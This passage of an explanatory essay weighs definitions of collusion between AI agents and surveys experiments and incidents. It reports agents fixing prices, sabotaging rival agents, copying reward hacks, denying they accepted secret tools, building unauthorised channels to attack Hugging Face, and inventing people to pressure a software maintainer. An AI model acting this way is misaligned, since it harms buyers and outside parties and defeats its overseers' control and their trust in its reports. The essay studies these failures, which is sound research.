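Uⱼ(π′) > Uⱼ(π) for every j in C, and Uᵢ(π′) < Uᵢ(π) for every i in V.

In words, all the colluders gain and all the victims lose. It is strongly collusive if π and π′ are both also Nash equilibria, which means no player could do better by changing only its own policy.

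In the lamp market, let π be competition at $20 and π′ an agreed price of $60, backed by the threat of a price war. Both shops gain and the buyers lose, so the agreement is weakly collusive. If γ is at least 1/2, neither shop gains by abandoning either arrangement on its own, so the agreement is also strongly collusive.

Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, applied the weak definition of collusion to language models playing Liar's Bar, a four-player bluffing game. Players put cards face down and claim they all match a target card. Only the next player may challenge the claim, and whoever loses the challenge risks elimination. When two of the players had a secret channel, they mostly used it to promise not to challenge each other. In one comparison with games without the channel, the partners' average score rose from 10.33 to 31.80, while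 the other two players' average fell from 3.89 to 3.06. Zeng and Rudzicz did not test for strong collusion because language models don't necessarily play Nash equilibria.

Whether the formula classifies an arrangement as collusive depends on the baseline. Suppose the lamp shops have fixed the price for years and now also begin to share vans. Compared with price fixing alone, their joint profit rises from $1,600 to $2,025 and the buyers' surplus rises from $800 to $1,012.50. Nobody loses, so the new arrangement is not collusive by that baseline. It is collusive if the baseline is competition, under which the buyers' surplus was $3,200.

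*Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) counts agents' behavior as collusion only if it leaves a third party worse off than a baseline, the Nash equilibrium, in which the agents do not sustain anything better for themselves. The agents must also have a "simple penal code", which consists of one course of action for them to follow and a punishment for each agent that departs from it. This definition works well for prices, but the right baseline is less clear for a coding agent and its checker, because nobody wanted them to compete.

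Whether cooperation counts as collusion also depends on whom the modeller includes, because Foxabbott and colleagues' definition requires the victims to be players in the game. If a model of the lamp market contains only the two shops, it has no victims and therefore no collusion, however high the price.

Even with a sensible baseline and a complete list of players, many acceptable actions cause harm. *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of an AI agent that tries to hack a data centre. A monitoring system alerts a human auditor, who shuts the agent down. The monitor and the auditor have achieved their goals at the agent's expense, so by this definition they have colluded against it. One reply points out that two friends who improve a business plan together may hurt rival businesses, which people regard as fair competition.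 *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* lists market competitors among the possible victims of collusion, so its definition seems to need a further test to allow ordinary joint ventures.

### Secrecy

Another reply to the LessWrong post proposes such a test. It argues that dictionaries consistently define collusion as a secret agreement. Agents that share out a large coding task are therefore cooperating if they would happily tell an outsider about it, and colluding if they want to keep the arrangement hidden. This test handles the data centre example well. A monitor that keeps quiet for the agent's sake is colluding against the auditor, but one that reports the agent and tells the agent so is not colluding.

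The post somewhat favors this test for safety research. People are still more powerful than AI systems, so the most frightening kinds of coordination between agents would have to be secret.

However, many harmless arrangements are secret. Friends plan surprise parties, and the AI mediator discussed at the Cooperative AI Foundation's retreat would be useful because it keeps each side's possible concessions confidential. Harmful arrangements can also be public. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes a European Commission case in which container shipping companies signalled future price rises to each other through public announcements. These announcements had made coordination easier, so the Commission made the companies stop publishing non-binding plans.

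The test is also hard to apply to the best-known recent case. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing used unintended communication channels and coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Many people called this collusion, but the LessWrong post cites the investigators' finding that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to evade detection by humans. When they tried to alter records, they were apparently trying to fool an automated scorer. A reply objects that if the agents wanted to delete logs, they must also have wanted to hide the message board that repeated the logs' contents.

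A ban on secrecy also needs a rule about what agents must disclose. Large groups of agents exchange far more messages than anyone could read, so an order to disclose everything would be useless. As another reply notes, agents would be tempted to game an order to disclose only what is surprising.

### Breach of what the principal or operator allowed

The remaining approach is to ask whether the agents broke the rules someone set for them. *Mitigating collusive self-preference by redaction and paraphrasing*, another LessWrong post, defines collusion as an agent's failure to keep to its assigned role because of its interaction with other agents. By this definition, an AI judge that is meant to grade essays on their merits would arguably be colluding if it favoured those by copies of itself, even if the writers knew nothing about it. Idowu and colleagues also include harm, saying that collusion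 usually means a coordinated departure from rules or norms to gain an advantage at others' expense.

Rose and colleagues offer a formal version. They want to detect collusion from the activity inside language models, so they need a definition that can be used to tell whether any group is colluding at any moment. They doubt that Foxabbott and colleagues' definition would work for this, because language models may not have consistent utilities and may not be rational enough for Nash equilibria to be relevant. An agent may also be a colluder at one point and a victim at another. They argue that in the Hugging Face case, none of the agents was worse off, and they were better off only in terms of the goals OpenAI had set, so the harm that mattered was to an outside party.

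In their framework, N is the set of all agents. An agent i that acts at time t chooses between a socially beneficial action, a_soc, and a harmful one, a_self. The agent's own view of the matter is irrelevant, because an outside party such as the platform's operator decides which action is which. The agent's history, hᵢₜ, contains what it has observed up to that time. G is any group of at least two agents from N, so a system of four agents has 11 possible groups. The group colludes at time t if two conditions hold:

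- i≤t(G) = 1, which means that all the agents in G have communicated with each other by time t, whether directly, through other agents or by observing one another's earlier actions.
- aᵢ(hᵢₜ) = a_self for every i in G, which means that every agent in the group, given its history, takes the harmful action.

Rose and colleagues would ideally also require that the communication caused the harmful actions. Testing this would mean rerunning events without the messages, which is often impossible, so their definition requires only a correlation between the two. As a result, two agents that can see each other's work and independently decide to cheat count as a colluding group. Two copies of a model that both charge $60 because of their shared training do not count as colluding if neither has seen the other's prices. Rose and colleagues would call that coordination, which by their definition requires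 neither communication nor harm.

Rose and colleagues' criticism of utilities is fair for agents that have no explicit goal, but it matters less where there are profits or scores to count, as in the lamp market and Liar's Bar. The main strength of their approach is that it lets an operator write down in advance what its agents may not do, but its main weakness is that the operator may welcome the harmful result. If both lamp shops run their own agents and are pleased with the price of $60, neither will label that price as harmful. Rose and colleagues do allow outside parties to judge, and they mention OpenAI and Hugging Face as judges of the harm in that incident. But the formula takes the labels as given and cannot settle a dispute between two judges.

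### Five cases

The table applies the criteria to five cases. In the test case, several agents that a company is evaluating separately pass each other the answers. In the delivery case, agents working for two courier companies plan routes so that their vans do not block the same streets. In the fraud case, a company's agents discover that it is cheating its customers, confer, and send the evidence to the authorities.

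| | Does it harm a third party? | Is it secret? | Does it breach what the principal or operator allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sellers' agents fix a price | Yes, the buyers | Usually | Not if the sellers approve |
| Agents share test answers | Yes, anyone who relies on the scores | Usually | Yes |
| Delivery agents agree on routes | Usually not | No | No |
| Agents jointly report their operator's fraud | Yes, the operator | Yes, until they report it | Probably |
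| Buyers' agents bargain as a group | Yes, the sellers | No | No |

Sharing test answers is easy to classify, since it normally meets every criterion and hardly anyone would defend it. Agreeing on routes normally meets none, but a small change to the agreement could reverse that. If the couriers' agents also agree which company serves which neighbourhood, customers lose the benefit of competition. Idowu and colleagues report that in 2025 the European Commission fined the food delivery companies Delivery Hero and Glovo €329 million for a cartel that, among other things, divided up geographic markets.

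Price fixing shows the weakness of defining unwanted cooperation by what the agents' principals want. The sellers want the higher price, so their agents are doing as they were told. The agreement is a breach only if the relevant rules include competition law as well as the sellers' instructions. If the agents learn to match each other's published prices, there may be no secrecy either, so harm would be the only remaining basis for calling the cooperation unwanted.

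Harm alone, however, cannot distinguish the sellers' cartel from the buyers' group. Suppose the buyers' agents force the lamp price from $60 back to $20. The shops lose $1,600 relative to the cartel price, so if harm is the test, the buyers have colluded against them. One might try to fix this by adding up everyone's gains and losses. Only the cartel would then count as collusion, because it reduced the total surplus and the buyers' group restores it.

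But this test would also approve some agreements that cost buyers a great deal. Suppose the shops could cut the cost of a lamp from $20 to nothing, but only by cooperating so closely that they also fixed the price. They would charge $50 and sell 50 lamps, making a profit of $2,500 and leaving buyers a surplus of $1,250. The total of $3,750 is more than the $3,200 under competition, although the buyers have lost $1,950. Whether such a deal is acceptable depends on a value judgment about how much weight the buyers should get.

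The fraud case is the most awkward because it probably meets all three criteria, yet many people would still be glad the agents acted as they did. Others would object that the agents may have misread the accounts, and that a company can hardly rely on agents that secretly confer about whether to obey it. Both sides could agree on what the agents did and still disagree about whether it was collusion.

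Combining the criteria does not help much. A rule that required harm, secrecy and breach together would forbid the fraud report but allow the price cartel whenever the sellers approved of it. A rule that required only one would forbid the buyers' group and the surprise party.

### The boundary problem

Idowu and colleagues use the term "boundary problem" for the difficulty of distinguishing beneficial cooperation from harmful collusion. Part of the difficulty is finding evidence, because agents with shared training data, similar designs or the same surroundings may behave alike without coordinating. Agents that do coordinate may leave no meeting minutes or written agreement to prove it. Overly aggressive monitoring penalises useful cooperation and may make agents so cautious that they stop attempting it, but monitoring that is too weak misses real collusion.

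The paper suggests using a separate baseline for each field, describing what competitive behaviour would normally look like there, instead of a universal threshold. For example, an investigator who knows that shops pay $20 for a lamp can see that a retail price of $60 is suspicious, but one who believes they pay $55 will think the market is competitive. The paper acknowledges that new uses of AI may have no reliable record of competitive behaviour.

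Even if an investigator had every message between the company's agents and knew exactly why they reported the fraud, people would still disagree about whether the agents should have. For this reason, the Cooperative AI Foundation seems right to teach that there is no clear-cut technical distinction between wanted and unwanted cooperation.

The LessWrong post makes the same point about AI companies. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to slow down the training of new models for safety. This would be structurally similar to an agreement between earlier technology firms to save money by doing less research, which would have deprived customers of better and cheaper products. Anyone who approves of the first agreement and condemns the second has to argue about how dangerous advanced AI is. The post concludes that no anti-collusion measure can target collusion as such, and that it will be hard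 to enable agents to coordinate in wanted settings but not in similar unwanted ones.

The word "collusion" is still useful, and it isn't arbitrary. Whether someone walking across a field is trespassing depends on whether they have permission, which can't be determined by studying how they walk. People can still apply the concept because the law specifies who may give permission. One reply to the post similarly says that collusion is as well defined as human values are, which is true but doesn't much help someone drafting a regulation.

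### Who decides what is unwanted

A law or technical standard against collusion between AI agents has to specify who decides which cooperation is unwanted. If it only defines collusion as undesirable cooperation, the companies that run the agents will decide by default.

When agents work for a single principal, it is often acceptable to let that principal decide which cooperation is wanted. A company is well placed to decide that its coding agent and the agent that checks it may discuss the specification but not the verdict, and it bears much of the harm if it decides badly.

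It is not acceptable when the costs fall on others, as they do with the lamp cartel. An online marketplace operator that earns a commission on every sale may prefer high prices and ban buyers' groups, even if it seems more neutral than the sellers. Competition authorities are more independent and already judge such agreements between firms, but their expertise is in markets. Most would have little to contribute on agents that share test answers or undermine a safety check.

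A workable rule would probably divide the task. Principals could set limits for their own agents, legislators could add prohibitions that no principal may waive, and a regulator for each field could rule on disputed cases and publish its baseline for measuring harm. Legislators would have to deal with reports of fraud separately, because the operator has an obvious interest in calling them collusion. Idowu and colleagues note that a 2019 EU directive already requires member states to provide human employees with safe channels for reporting breaches of EU law and protection from retaliation. Legislators would need to decide whether AI agents may use such channels, and whether several agents may confer before reporting.

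## What experiments show about cooperating and colluding agents

Most of the language models in *CoopEval* defect in a one-off prisoner's dilemma when told to score as many points as possible. The study, whose funders include the Cooperative AI Foundation and Macroscopic Ventures, covered six models from 2024 and 2025: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning before it answers. The models also played three other games. In a public goods game, three players each choose whether to pay into a pot that benefits all of them. In a trust game, one player can invest and the other can share the returns or keep them. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a price and the one with the lower price gets a bonus, much as in Conitzer and Oesterheld's quality game. Five of the six models almost always defected. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated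 about half the time, but contributed only about a fifth of the time in the public goods game.

On its own, this is weak evidence that the models are uncooperative, because defecting is the right answer for a player that cares only about its own points. A better test is whether they cooperate once cooperation pays. *CoopEval* therefore added four arrangements from game theory:

- With repetition, the same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round, and each sees what the other did in the last three rounds.
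- With reputation, players change partners every round but can see a new partner's recent record. A second version also shows how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.
- With mediation, players can hand their decision to a mediator whose plan is public. The plan might be to cooperate for both players if both delegate, and to defect for a player who delegates alone.
- With contracts, players agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

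Each model drafts a proposed mediator or contract, and the players vote on which one to use. Contracts are the most direct solution. In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0. Suppose a contract makes anyone who defects pay the other player 2. Each player then does better by cooperating, which brings 2 whatever the other player does. Defecting brings only 1, because a player who defects against a cooperator gives up 2 of the 3 gained, and the two payments cancel out if both defect.

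The table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually switch to the models that score better.

| Arrangement | All six models equally common | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation (partner's record) | 0.32 | not tested |
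| Reputation (longer record) | 0.23 | not tested |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The poor result for reputation casts some doubt on the idea that agents will behave well if they have identifiers and a record to protect. The models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history. In theory, all four arrangements can sustain full cooperation, so the differences seem to come from how the models used them.

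A cartel could use every one of these arrangements. The games in *CoopEval* contain no customers, so a high score doesn't show whether a model would be willing to fix prices. This is why the paper warns about collusion.

Greater ability does not seem to produce cooperation by itself. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that models with stronger reasoning cooperated less in public goods games. Yadav and colleagues (2026) removed the conflict of interest in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*. Each agent needed information that other agents held, and agents lost nothing by sending it. Under identical conditions, some models reached about 80% of the maximum performance while others stayed below 20%, and capability did not predict which models did better. Some agents withheld information or sent it late even though they had nothing to gain.

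### Agents that get in each other's way

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes tests of Claude models on longer, more practical tasks. In one, groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game together. Agents running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 wrote hundreds of changes to the code, many of which conflicted, and then abandoned most of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided this problem mainly by not editing each other's files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still got their changes accepted. All the games were bad, even those built by agents that coordinated well.

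Even where coordination seemed to help, the gain was hard to measure. A group of 45 Mythos Preview agents with a shared forum found 266 security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Agents working independently found 21, but they processed only about a quarter as much text. Roughly half of the flaws the group found were in code that the independent agents had no instructions to search. In the code that both searched, the cost per flaw was about the same.

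In another test, Anthropic gave three copies of a model incompatible goals. Each had to translate the same program into a different programming language, and none knew about the others at first. Anthropic ran 120 episodes of up to four hours with each model. With every model, the agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and they retaliated. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and disguised their own code as another agent's. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had locked the others out.

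In many of the truces, the agents cleaned up the damage, explained the conflict and asked a human to step in, which is probably what their principals would have wanted. But in several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a contest to see which programming language performed best. In one, the agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The other two agents lost, conceded and gave up on what their users had asked for. Anthropic counts this as a truce, but a user whose agent gave up its task without asking might call it collusion, because the agents jointly departed from their instructions.

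These were all copies of one company's models, and the company was testing its own products. Agents from different developers may be less alike and therefore clash in other ways.

### Teammates with a private channel

*Colosseum* tests for collusion in teams that are supposed to cooperate. In one of its settings, each agent chooses a software task for the engineer it represents. The team scores more for completing many important tasks at low cost and loses points when two agents choose the same task. The researchers picked two agents at random and gave them a private channel, without suggesting what it was for. In a separate condition, they told the two agents that they belonged to a secret coalition and had to maximise its joint reward.

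They measured collusion in two ways. The first measure is based on the agents' actions. An agent's regret is the extra reward it could have had by changing only its own choice, and the pair's advantage is the other agents' average regret minus the pair's average regret. If the others each missed out on 5 points and the pair on 2 points each, the advantage is 3. For the second measure, a language model reads the agents' messages and rates them from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 5. The table compares both measures on the same problems with and without the channel.

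| | No instruction to collude | Instruction to collude |
|---|---|---|
| Models whose pairs had a larger advantage | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models whose rating rose by at least one point | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

The paper's abstract states that most models show a propensity to collude when they get the private channel. The paper's statistical tests do not support this for actions. The advantage was larger with the channel for 11 of 19 models, which is close to the half expected by chance if the channel had no effect. The average advantage rose by 0.31, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19. GPT-4.1-mini showed a significant gain in a longer test with 50 repetitions, but the researchers had selected it because its first result was high.

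The result for the messages is statistically clearer but harder to interpret. The average rating rose by 0.51 (confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). However, level 2 on the main scale means "mild coordination that could be normal cooperation". If a quarter of the conversations moved from 0 to 2, the average would rise by half a point without one clear case of collusion. In the paper's own example of unprompted collusion, an agent says which task it will take, suggests one that suits its partner, and proposes that they avoid duplicates, which most team leaders would welcome. By contrast, a pair told to collude planned to keep nudging the others towards the heavy work.

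*Colosseum* also reports that models with higher ratings, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote longer messages and were more willing to coordinate, so the rating may partly measure cooperativeness. A better judge would probably not solve this problem. Three people who rated 36 of the conversations agreed fairly well on whether collusion had occurred but less well on whether agents had planned to persuade, deceive or manipulate others. The AI judge matched the human consensus about as well as an individual person did. The design also cannot fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of having a second place to talk.

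The instruction to collude had a much larger effect, though pairs often failed to carry out their plans. A plain instruction to maximise the pair's reward worked better than detailed instructions to deceive the others. These results show what an attacker or a careless operator could get the models to do, but they provide little evidence of what the models would do without such instructions.

### Accepting a secret advantage

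Zeng and Rudzicz tested whether models would take up an opportunity to collude. In the bluffing game Liar's Bar, they offered twelve models two tools to use with a partner, a secret channel and a secret strategic hint. Refusing carried no penalty. The standard offer described the tools as secret and unfair to the other players, and ten of the twelve models accepted both at least 98% of the time.

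The researchers then tried five other wordings. The neutral version kept the tool private but did not mention unfairness or beating opponents. Another no longer attributed the tool to the game's designer, and a third only dropped the description of the advantage as unfair. The last two raised ethical concerns, and one of them also warned of penalties. The table shows how often five of the models accepted the secret channel when offered it under three of the six wordings.

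| Model | Openly unfair | Neutral | With ethical concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 100% | 3% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 100% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 58% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

A company would conclude that Claude Sonnet 4.5 refuses to collude if it tested only the openly unfair offer, and the opposite if it tested only the neutral one. The model's refusals don't show a concern for fairness, because it also refused tools that were available to all players on equal terms, which Qwen2.5-72B accepted.

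Newer models were just as sensitive to wording. When the prompt did not mention an outside evaluator, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 all accepted every neutral offer of the channel. Opus 5 also accepted every openly unfair offer, but only 20% of them when the prompt said an evaluator could see its decision. Sonnet 5 refused even the neutral offer whenever the prompt mentioned an evaluator, including one who could not see the decision. After accepting a secret tool, Sonnet 5 always denied having done so when it had to report to someone who could not check the record, while Opus 5 never denied it.

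Zeng and Rudzicz count a model as willing to collude when it accepts the tool, before it has harmed anyone. A private channel might have innocent uses, although it is hard to think of many in a game where every player competes with every other. They observed play with the tools only in four small models, so it is unclear what the larger ones would have done with them. The small models colluded once they had the channel. They challenged another player at 31% of opportunities, down from 98%, and about three quarters of their messages contained a promise not to challenge the partner. They worked out this arrangement themselves, whereas agents given the strategic hint were advised to spare their partners.

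In a second game, Cleanup, whether players count as colluding can depend on the baseline. Players collect apples, which grow only if someone keeps a river clean, and they can briefly freeze one another. After two players got a secret channel, the average score of the other two fell from 5.54 to 0.32. The partners' average also fell, from 6.79 to 5.87, though this change was not statistically significant. Foxabbott and colleagues' definition requires every colluder to gain, so by this before-and-after comparison the partners had not colluded. Zeng and Rudzicz classify this case as collusion by comparing the partners' total scores with those in games where nobody had the channel.

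### Sellers that match prices

Anthropic also ran a pricing game in which three to eight agents sold goods bought at the same wholesale price. Each aimed to maximise its own profit, and nobody told them to collude. When they had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. One agent argued in the first round that a price war would only hurt everyone's margin, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Their messages record the agreement, which is strong evidence of a cartel in that experiment.

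When the company removed every direct channel, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but matching prices alone cannot establish it, because two lamp shops that compete hard also charge the same price, $20. Showing collusion requires knowing whether the price stays above the competitive level and what happens to a seller that undercuts it. The company does not give the prices, the share of games in which agents colluded, or the names of the models. Removing an open channel may not stop communication either, since earlier research has shown that language model agents can exchange covert messages.

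Players in the pricing game received almost the same instruction as those in *CoopEval*, who were told to maximise their own points and often cooperated when they played each other repeatedly. In the pricing game, the same behaviour comes at customers' expense.

Similar agents do not always reach an agreement that benefits them all. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, Anthropic's agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which lowered everyone's reward. Copies of one model tend to make the same choice, which can help or hurt them depending on what they choose.

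### Cheating that spreads without an agreement

Agents can also start breaking a rule together without agreeing to. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents, each with its design and predictions fixed in advance. Reward hacking means passing a test by exploiting a flaw in it. The agents got programming problems in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade code written just to satisfy the test and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

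Seven percent of agents that worked alone cheated. In teams, agents could open a shared record of what their teammates had submitted. When it showed a cheat that the automatic check had accepted, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when it showed only honest work. Rejecting cheats did not fully prevent other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer turned down 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one in the record still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

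Vaid counted code as cheating if it passed the faulty test and a language model, which did not know which condition the code came from, confirmed that it broke the rules. This is a clearer criterion than a rating of conversations, but it measures copying, which does not require agents to agree on anything or even encourage each other. A message in which the cheater endorsed its method made no difference: 53 of 84 agents cheated when they saw one, and 54 of 84 when they did not. A warning from an honest agent cut the number to 18. Agents may treat an accepted cheat as permission, or the cheat may simply show them code that works. The experiments give some support to both explanations.

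Whether this is collusion depends on the definition. Rose and colleagues would count it, because the agents had observed one another's work and all took an action the operator had labelled harmful. Foxabbott and colleagues would not, because no player in the experiment lost anything. Vaid calls it contagion, which seems the better word.

The main result comes from a narrow setting. The first 14 experiments all used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, every task contained the same kind of flaw, and in most experiments the researcher planted the first cheat. Results for other models varied greatly. With one accepted cheat in the record, GPT-4.1 cheated in 86% of cases, up from 9%, and GPT-5.6 Terra in 58%, up from 17%. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Still, models that rarely cheated alone often cheated in a group, so testing agents one at a time can miss the problem. The Cooperative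 AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* likewise concludes from real cases that a group of individually safe agents may not be safe.

### What each study counts

The criteria from the previous section give different verdicts on these results, even if the facts are not in dispute.

| | Did it harm a third party? | Was it secret? | Did it break the agents' rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
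| Teammates with a private channel and no instruction to collude | Not reliably | Yes, on a channel that the researchers supplied | No clear breach |
| Bluffing players who promise not to challenge each other | Yes, the other players | Yes | No, the game offered the channel |
| Sellers who match prices on a public board | Only if the price is above the competitive one | No | No |
| Programming agents that copy a cheat | Nobody in the experiment | No | Yes |

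The four studies use different criteria for collusion: a gap in rewards, a rating of messages, a decision to accept a tool, a price and a forbidden piece of code. Their results therefore can't be added up to estimate how often AI agents collude. The agents also had different degrees of choice. The price-fixing sellers with a private channel came up with collusion themselves, with profit as their only goal. The bluffing players accepted an invitation to form an alliance, and some of the teammates in *Colosseum* carried out an order. Anyone who says that models "collude" should specify which of these they mean, because a company can more easily stop ordering agents to collude than remove their motive for doing so.

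### Whether better cooperators collude more

None of these studies measures cooperation and collusion independently in the same set of models. *CoopEval* has no victims in its games. Zeng and Rudzicz and Vaid measure unwanted behaviour but not how well the same models cooperate when people want them to. Anthropic tests both but does not name the models in the pricing game, so nobody can check whether the models that make peace most often also fix prices most often. It does conclude that capability and prosocial behaviour are separate, since its most capable models often locked rivals out before making a truce.

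*Colosseum* comes closest to testing whether cooperative skill and collusion are linked, because it records, for 19 models, both how well the team does and how much the colluding pair gains. But both figures come from the same choices in the same game, so team performance is not an independent measure of cooperative ability. The paper's two measures of collusion also disagree about which models collude most. Across models that had no instruction to collude, the correlation between them was −0.24, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Larger models tended to gain less from the private channel than smaller ones. This is weak evidence against a simple link between skill and collusion, because a model's size is a poor guide to how well it cooperates.

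Claude Sonnet 4.5 appears in three of the studies. In *CoopEval*, it did well with a mediator, scoring 0.86, but scored 0.56 under contracts, where it was sometimes too generous. In Liar's Bar, it accepted every neutrally worded offer of a secret channel. In *Colosseum*, its messages looked more collusive once it had a private channel. These results fit the idea that a model willing to cooperate is also willing to collude, but they cover only one model, and the *Colosseum* rating may have picked up ordinary coordination. Comparisons between developers are just as uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, but Vaid cites another study in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

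Together, the studies support the narrower claim that the same kinds of models can fail to cooperate in one setting and collude in another, and that modest changes to the setting can determine which happens. Those changes include whether the agents meet again, whether they can talk, how someone words an offer, and what they see other agents do without being punished. This justifies testing for both problems, but it does not show that training models to cooperate better will make them collude more.

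A direct test would not be hard to design. Researchers could put many models in a market like the one for lamps, let their agents make deals about both deliveries and prices, and measure the buyers' losses. Running the test with an instruction to fix prices, with no instruction, and with a ban would help separate the agents' ability to collude from their inclination to do so. If the models that made the best delivery deals also fixed prices most often without being asked, that would directly support a link between cooperation and collusion. For now, the link rests mainly on the argument that both need the same abilities.

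## How preventing one failure can make another more likely

Suppose the two lamp shops share a delivery van, and each shop's agent sends its orders to the driver in one of two file formats. The driver can only combine the orders if both agents choose the same format. If the agents can't communicate and each chooses at random, their formats differ half the time. A channel between them solves this, because once one agent has written "format A", the other has no reason to choose anything else. But either agent can also use the channel to propose that both shops charge $60.

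Suppose a mismatch costs the shops $200 in late deliveries. Without a channel they lose $100 a round on average, and a channel saves them that money. If the agents also fix the price, total surplus falls by $800, as in the earlier example. If p is the probability that they do, the channel does more harm than good when 800p > 100, or p > 1/8. The buyers lose $2,400 from a fixed price, so unless the shops pass on some of the saving, the channel leaves buyers worse off on average at any p above zero.

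The agents could also agree on a format without a channel. If each can see what the other chose last time, they can choose at random until they match, after one mismatch on average, and then keep that format. But seeing each other's past choices also lets sellers match prices, as Anthropic's agents did through a public listings board. A rule that everyone uses format A would solve the problem without giving the agents anything to collude with. Hammond and colleagues list norms and conventions alongside communication as ways to reduce miscoordination. However, people can only write rules for problems they foresee, and agents are useful largely because they can deal with problems that nobody foresaw.

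### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI built an unauthorised communication channel. The company was running ExploitGym, which tests whether an agent can break into software by using a particular flaw, and it wanted each agent to work alone. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and some were probably impossible. On 8 July, an agent stuck on one of these tasks used a shared internal service to leave a note asking for help.

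METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that three hours after the note, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never took part.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they believed an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the flags. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

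The agents assigned each other work and set up rules for vetoing risky steps. Some put their own tasks at risk to gather information for the group, and several crashed as a result. "Recruiters" looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. The volunteers gave up their own chance of passing, which qualifies Rose and colleagues' view that none of the agents was worse off.

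Agents also changed each other's minds about what was acceptable. One recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised, and stopped. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission. But agents could restrain each other too. When one proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, another told it not to. Some agents left the group because they thought its activity was unethical.

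Collusion did not rule out miscoordination. Agents overwrote each other's work and ignored requests to pause. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal before going ahead with it.

OpenAI trains its models to delegate work to other agents and communicate with them through an official tool. It considers communication between agents harmless in itself, but believes its models carried this habit over to channels they improvised. In one training run that contributed to the main model involved, OpenAI found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, while serious forms, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

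If OpenAI is right, training meant to help agents work together also helped them collude. That would be the clearest real example of this trade-off, but the only evidence for it comes from OpenAI. METR's investigators did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, which was outside their agreed scope. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises and relied heavily on AI to analyse the records. Cheating and attempts to probe the computer system also became more common in training, so the increase in serious communication may partly reflect a general willingness to break rules.

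In the test, OpenAI had not applied the safeguards it uses for customers. It later found that its standard ChatGPT set-up could make such break-ins more than 100 times less likely.

### A smaller case with another company's model

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found something similar later that month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 attempts by agents at a cybersecurity challenge. In 10 of these attempts, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, mostly in one sustained effort by a single agent.

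That agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. An agent also posted public messages in which it offered to collaborate with others working on the same challenge and explained how to reuse accounts it had left behind. Later agents found and used them, although AISI had started each run as a separate test.

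AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some safety filters. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe the challenge had no legitimate solution. AISI is unsure when the agents understood they were dealing with real people. It found no resulting harm and cautions that a few events under unusual conditions can't show how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

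The collaboration was much looser than at OpenAI, but it involved another company's model. Training with a collaboration tool can explain both incidents only if Anthropic trains its models in a similar way, which seems likely, though the company has not confirmed it.

### How training agents for one purpose may cause another problem

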